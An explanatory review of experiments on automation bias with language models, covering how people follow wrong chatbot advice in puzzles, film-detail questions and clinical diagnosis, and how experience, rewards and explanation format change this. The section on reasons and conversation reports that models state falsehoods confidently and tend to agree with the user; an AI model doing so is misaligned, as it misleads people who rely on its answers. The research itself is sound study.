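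Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", a broad habit of giving up one's own reasoning, and distinguish it from automation bias, which they use to mean particular errors. They propose that AI now acts as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation, and Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where they work, presents it as equally influential. The experiments do not depend on this theory. They measured commission errors and recorded whether the final answer matched the AI's, not whether the person had tried to check it. Someone who worked through the puzzle, reached the tempting answer and saw the AI agree would count as having surrendered.

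*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer, an option that most studies of automation bias lack. The researchers chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, and questions that it nearly always got wrong. From the second experiment onward, everyone who received advice saw one of three wrong answers that the model had produced earlier.

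Across the three experiments that measured accuracy, when no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. They also almost stopped saying they did not know. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of questions without AI and 3% with it. Only one experiment measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

The fall in accuracy measures only part of the harm. Averaged over the same three experiments, people without AI answered about 27% of questions correctly, declined to answer 28% and answered 45% wrongly. With AI, they answered about 90% wrongly. Of that 45-point rise, 18 points came from questions people would otherwise have answered correctly and 27 from questions they would otherwise have declined. A doctor who would have asked a colleague but instead acts on a chatbot's wrong answer is an example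 of the second kind of error. An experiment that makes everyone choose a diagnosis cannot detect this shift from declining to answering wrongly.

The film questions show that people will give up a right answer, or an admission that they don't know, for a model's wrong answer. Together with Shaw and Nave's result, this is good evidence that automation bias occurs with language models. As with a computer's ECG report, a person has a question, sees an answer of unknown quality, and has to decide whether to use it. The film questions do not show how often language models mislead people, since the researchers picked them because the model failed on them.

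### Experience, time pressure and rewards

Experience seems to protect people from a language model's mistakes, as it did in the mammography experiment. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), 20 radiology residents read text descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case came with an estimated cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. The estimate either fitted the case or was off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one version of each case.

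| Residents | Right management with a fitting estimate | Right management with a misleading estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage (10) | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 points |
| Advanced (10) | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.4 points |
| All | 84.0% | 67.3% | 16.7 points |

The early-stage residents did worst when the patient had cancer and the estimate was misleadingly low. They chose the right management 48% of the time in these cases, compared with 92% when the estimate was fitting. The advanced residents were much better at recognising which estimates to doubt. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the early-stage residents.

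The experiment gives only a rough idea of the harm because it had ten residents in each group and no condition without AI. It is also a weak test of language models. ChatGPT wrote the cases, but the residents received a percentage and a standard sentence, much like the output of older software, and could not ask questions.

Less experienced people also have more to gain from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased output removed much of the benefit. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses for one case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, mostly those who had started with low accuracy, and worsened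 for 26 (14%). Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so these ratings did not show whether the AI's influence was good. Some of the students who got worse may have misused good advice or changed their minds for other reasons, so the 14% is not a rate of harm from wrong advice.

Time pressure had little effect on how often people followed wrong advice in two studies. Shaw and Nave gave some participants in their second experiment 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy both with and without AI, but people who opened the chat followed wrong advice about as often with the timer (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). Rosbach's pathologists also made the same number of negative switches with and without a countdown. Time pressure did make it harder to reject wrong advice and then find the right answer. In Shaw and Nave's combined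 data, people under time pressure did both in 6.2% of the cases where they consulted the AI and its advice was wrong, about 12 points less than without time pressure.

Rewards for accuracy have mixed effects, and the conclusion depends on the measure. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants in one group earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Shaw and Nave conclude that rewards and feedback reduce surrender, but the reward group was also much better at the puzzles without AI.

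| Group | Right without AI | Right with wrong advice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

The loss relative to unaided performance was, if anything, larger with rewards and feedback, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People who get more answers right on their own can also lose more of them. The unaided figures are less precise than the others because they come from only one puzzle per person.

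Marcoccia and colleagues found clearer evidence that a reward protects people from wrong advice, although their reward was smaller and came without feedback. Participants gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. In the two experiments that reminded them of these terms before every question, the loss of accuracy from wrong advice fell from 17 to 11 points and from 20 to 13. The reward did not raise unaided accuracy, because effort cannot help someone recall a detail from a film. Its main effect was to make people rely less on the AI. They asked for its advice less often and declined slightly more questions, though still far fewer than people without AI. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the reward's effect on people's willingness to decline, but it did not.

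These results broadly match the older research. Novices follow wrong advice more readily than experts, and a prominent warning seems to help, as in Kunar and Watson's work on mammograms. The effect of rewards is as uncertain as that of accountability was in earlier experiments. However, the evidence on warnings comes from a single trial. None of these experiments compared a language model with an older kind of aid on the same task, so they can show that a factor acts in the same direction for both, but not that it has an equally large effect.

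### Whether the size carries over

Shaw and Nave's participants made errors on 54.2% of puzzles without AI and 68.5% when the AI gave wrong advice, a risk ratio of 1.26, which matches the pooled figure from Goddard's four clinical studies. If a declined question counts as an error, the ratio for Marcoccia's film questions is 1.25.

Wrong advice raised errors by about a quarter with different aids, but this similarity is mostly a coincidence. Shaw and Nave's participants left the chat closed for nearly half of the wrong-advice puzzles. The estimated 27-point loss among those who opened it would give a ratio of about 1.5. In the film experiments, people without AI failed to give a right answer to 72.5% of questions, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.38. Counting only wrong answers as errors, and not declined questions, raises the ratio from 1.25 to about 2.

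The losses in percentage points vary for similar reasons.

| Experiment | Comparison condition | Share of advice that was wrong | Loss when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi's first trial | Error-free advice | Half | About 28 points (inferred) |
| Breast-imaging simulation | Fitting estimates | Half | 17 points |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | No AI | About half | 14 points |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, no reward | No AI | Nearly all | 18 points |

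Even two breast imaging experiments that made the same kind of comparison gave very different results. Advanced residents in the simulation lost about one point, while very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment lost 37. Residents are unlikely to be better than senior radiologists at resisting bad advice, but their task was easier. They read a written description of the findings, which let them skip the hardest part of the work, and chose from four management options. The radiologists had to interpret an image and give the exact category. Advice is also easier to check against a written case, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people are more prone to automation bias when checking is hard.

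Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched four databases up to June 2025 and found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies that compared clinical work with and without a language model. Only two could be pooled for accuracy. The risk ratio was 1.59, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 32.74, which is too wide to show whether using a model raised or lowered accuracy.

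This ratio has a different meaning from Goddard's 1.26, although both are above 1. Wang and colleagues counted correct answers, so a ratio above 1 means people did better with the model. They also averaged over all cases, so the result estimates net benefit, not harm from wrong advice.

The interval around the pooled estimate is so wide that the model could be cutting the number of correct answers to a twelfth or multiplying it by 33. The width probably comes from the Hartung-Knapp method. With the usual multiplier for the standard error, the interval would run from about 1.0 to 2.5, which is too narrow for only two studies.

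Two studies also contributed to the pooled result for broader scores of diagnosis and management. Clinicians scored 4.9 points higher with a model (0.7 to 9.1), but the prediction interval was −32 to 41 points. Time saved was close to zero in three studies. Documents written with a model were better, but factual errors remained common, at roughly 26% to 36%. Those errors would be useful for research on automation bias if someone recorded which ones the clinicians had noticed.

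### Reasons, conversation and rare mistakes

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that language models raise concerns that older aids did not. The models state false claims as fluently and confidently as true ones, can imitate an expert with citations and structured answers, and tend to agree with the user. Because they are useful for so many things, people may assume they are competent at everything. Each of these could make automation bias worse, but researchers have tested only some of them.

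The idea that fluent explanations mislead people is plausible, but Sánchez found no direct test of it among the studies in her review. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) came close to a direct test in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the output.

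| Form of advice | GPT-4's first answer right | Radiologists' accuracy against no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column separate cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct from those in which it was not. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with detailed reasoning as with almost none, which counts against the idea that longer explanations are always more persuasive. They followed wrong diagnoses much more often when these came first in a list. This is surprising because a list reminds the reader of the alternatives, and in three of the 20 cases the right diagnosis was further down the list.

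The evidence is weaker than 2,020 answers would suggest, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with a single diagnosis and seven with a list. These were partly different cases, so the errors in the lists may have been easier to believe. Some radiologists would also have reached the same wrong diagnosis without GPT-4. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three forms were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, so part of its benefit may be that GPT-4 was right more often in that form. The experiment also did not test the same wrong diagnosis in both hesitant and confident language.

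Automation bias could be less common with a chatbot than with an alert that appears unasked, because people can choose whether to use the chatbot. Having that choice reduced the bias among Shaw and Nave's participants, who ignored the assistant nearly half the time. But it gave almost no protection in Marcoccia's experiments, where people without a reward asked for advice on more than five of the six questions. The loss was 20 points in the last experiment, where advice appeared automatically, and 17 points when people had to request it, though these figures come from separate experiments and are only roughly comparable. People seem to consult the model most when they know least, so making it optional does little to protect them in those cases.

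Researchers know much less about how conversation affects automation bias. No experiment described here compared people who could ask follow-up questions with people who could not. Such questions might expose a mistake or produce a more convincing defence of it. Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments could question the assistant as much as they liked, but hidden instructions fixed its answers, so they could not have persuaded it to correct an error as they might a normal chatbot.

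A model's tendency to agree with its user also makes automation bias harder to measure. Suppose a doctor suspects the wrong disease, mentions it in the question, and the chatbot agrees. A before-and-after study records no negative switch because the doctor's answer was wrong both times, although a neutral aid might have corrected it. Responses to partly correct advice are also hard to classify, because someone who accepts three sound points and one false one has neither followed nor rejected the advice in the sense that most experiments use.

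The largest untested difference is probably how often the advice is wrong. In all the planted-error experiments, at least one group received wrong advice about half the time or more. A good model answering routine questions will be wrong much less often, but its mistakes may be harder to spot than ones researchers designed to be recognisable. When errors are rare, people could become less watchful, as with other reliable automation, and follow a larger share of them, although there would be fewer to follow. With the gains and losses from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, an assistant that is right 90% of the time would raise overall accuracy by about 21 points, and one that is right 36% of the time would break even. This assumes that people treat a reliable assistant as they treated one that was wrong half the time. Marcoccia and colleagues list the same gap among their limitations, noting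 that no one has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

Evidence from real work is scarce. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* that rigorous, patient-centred evidence remains scarce.

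*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot called PreA. A classifier trained to distinguish notes written with PreA's help from notes written without it did little better than chance. There were also no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The paper presents these results as compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content. They are reassuring about wholesale copying, but they provide little evidence about whether doctors accepted the chatbot's mistakes. If PreA usually suggested what the doctors would have written anyway, their notes would look the same even if they had accepted every suggestion, and a few harmful errors would not be enough for a classifier to detect.

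Reports of real-world harm are even harder to interpret. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Incidents involving over-reliance increased as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all reported incidents over the decade to 2025. However, the database covers every kind of AI, not just language models, and it doesn't count the times people used AI without incident.

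Models also change faster than researchers can study them. Qazi's first trial used ChatGPT-4o and the second ChatGPT-5.1. Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives, but were often right on the others. With a newer model, the same participants would probably have done better than people without AI instead of worse. An experiment with an outdated model can still show how people respond to a wrong answer, since a planted error does not depend on which model supposedly made it. It cannot show how often people will get wrong answers from newer models, and their readiness to believe a model may change as they get used to better ones.
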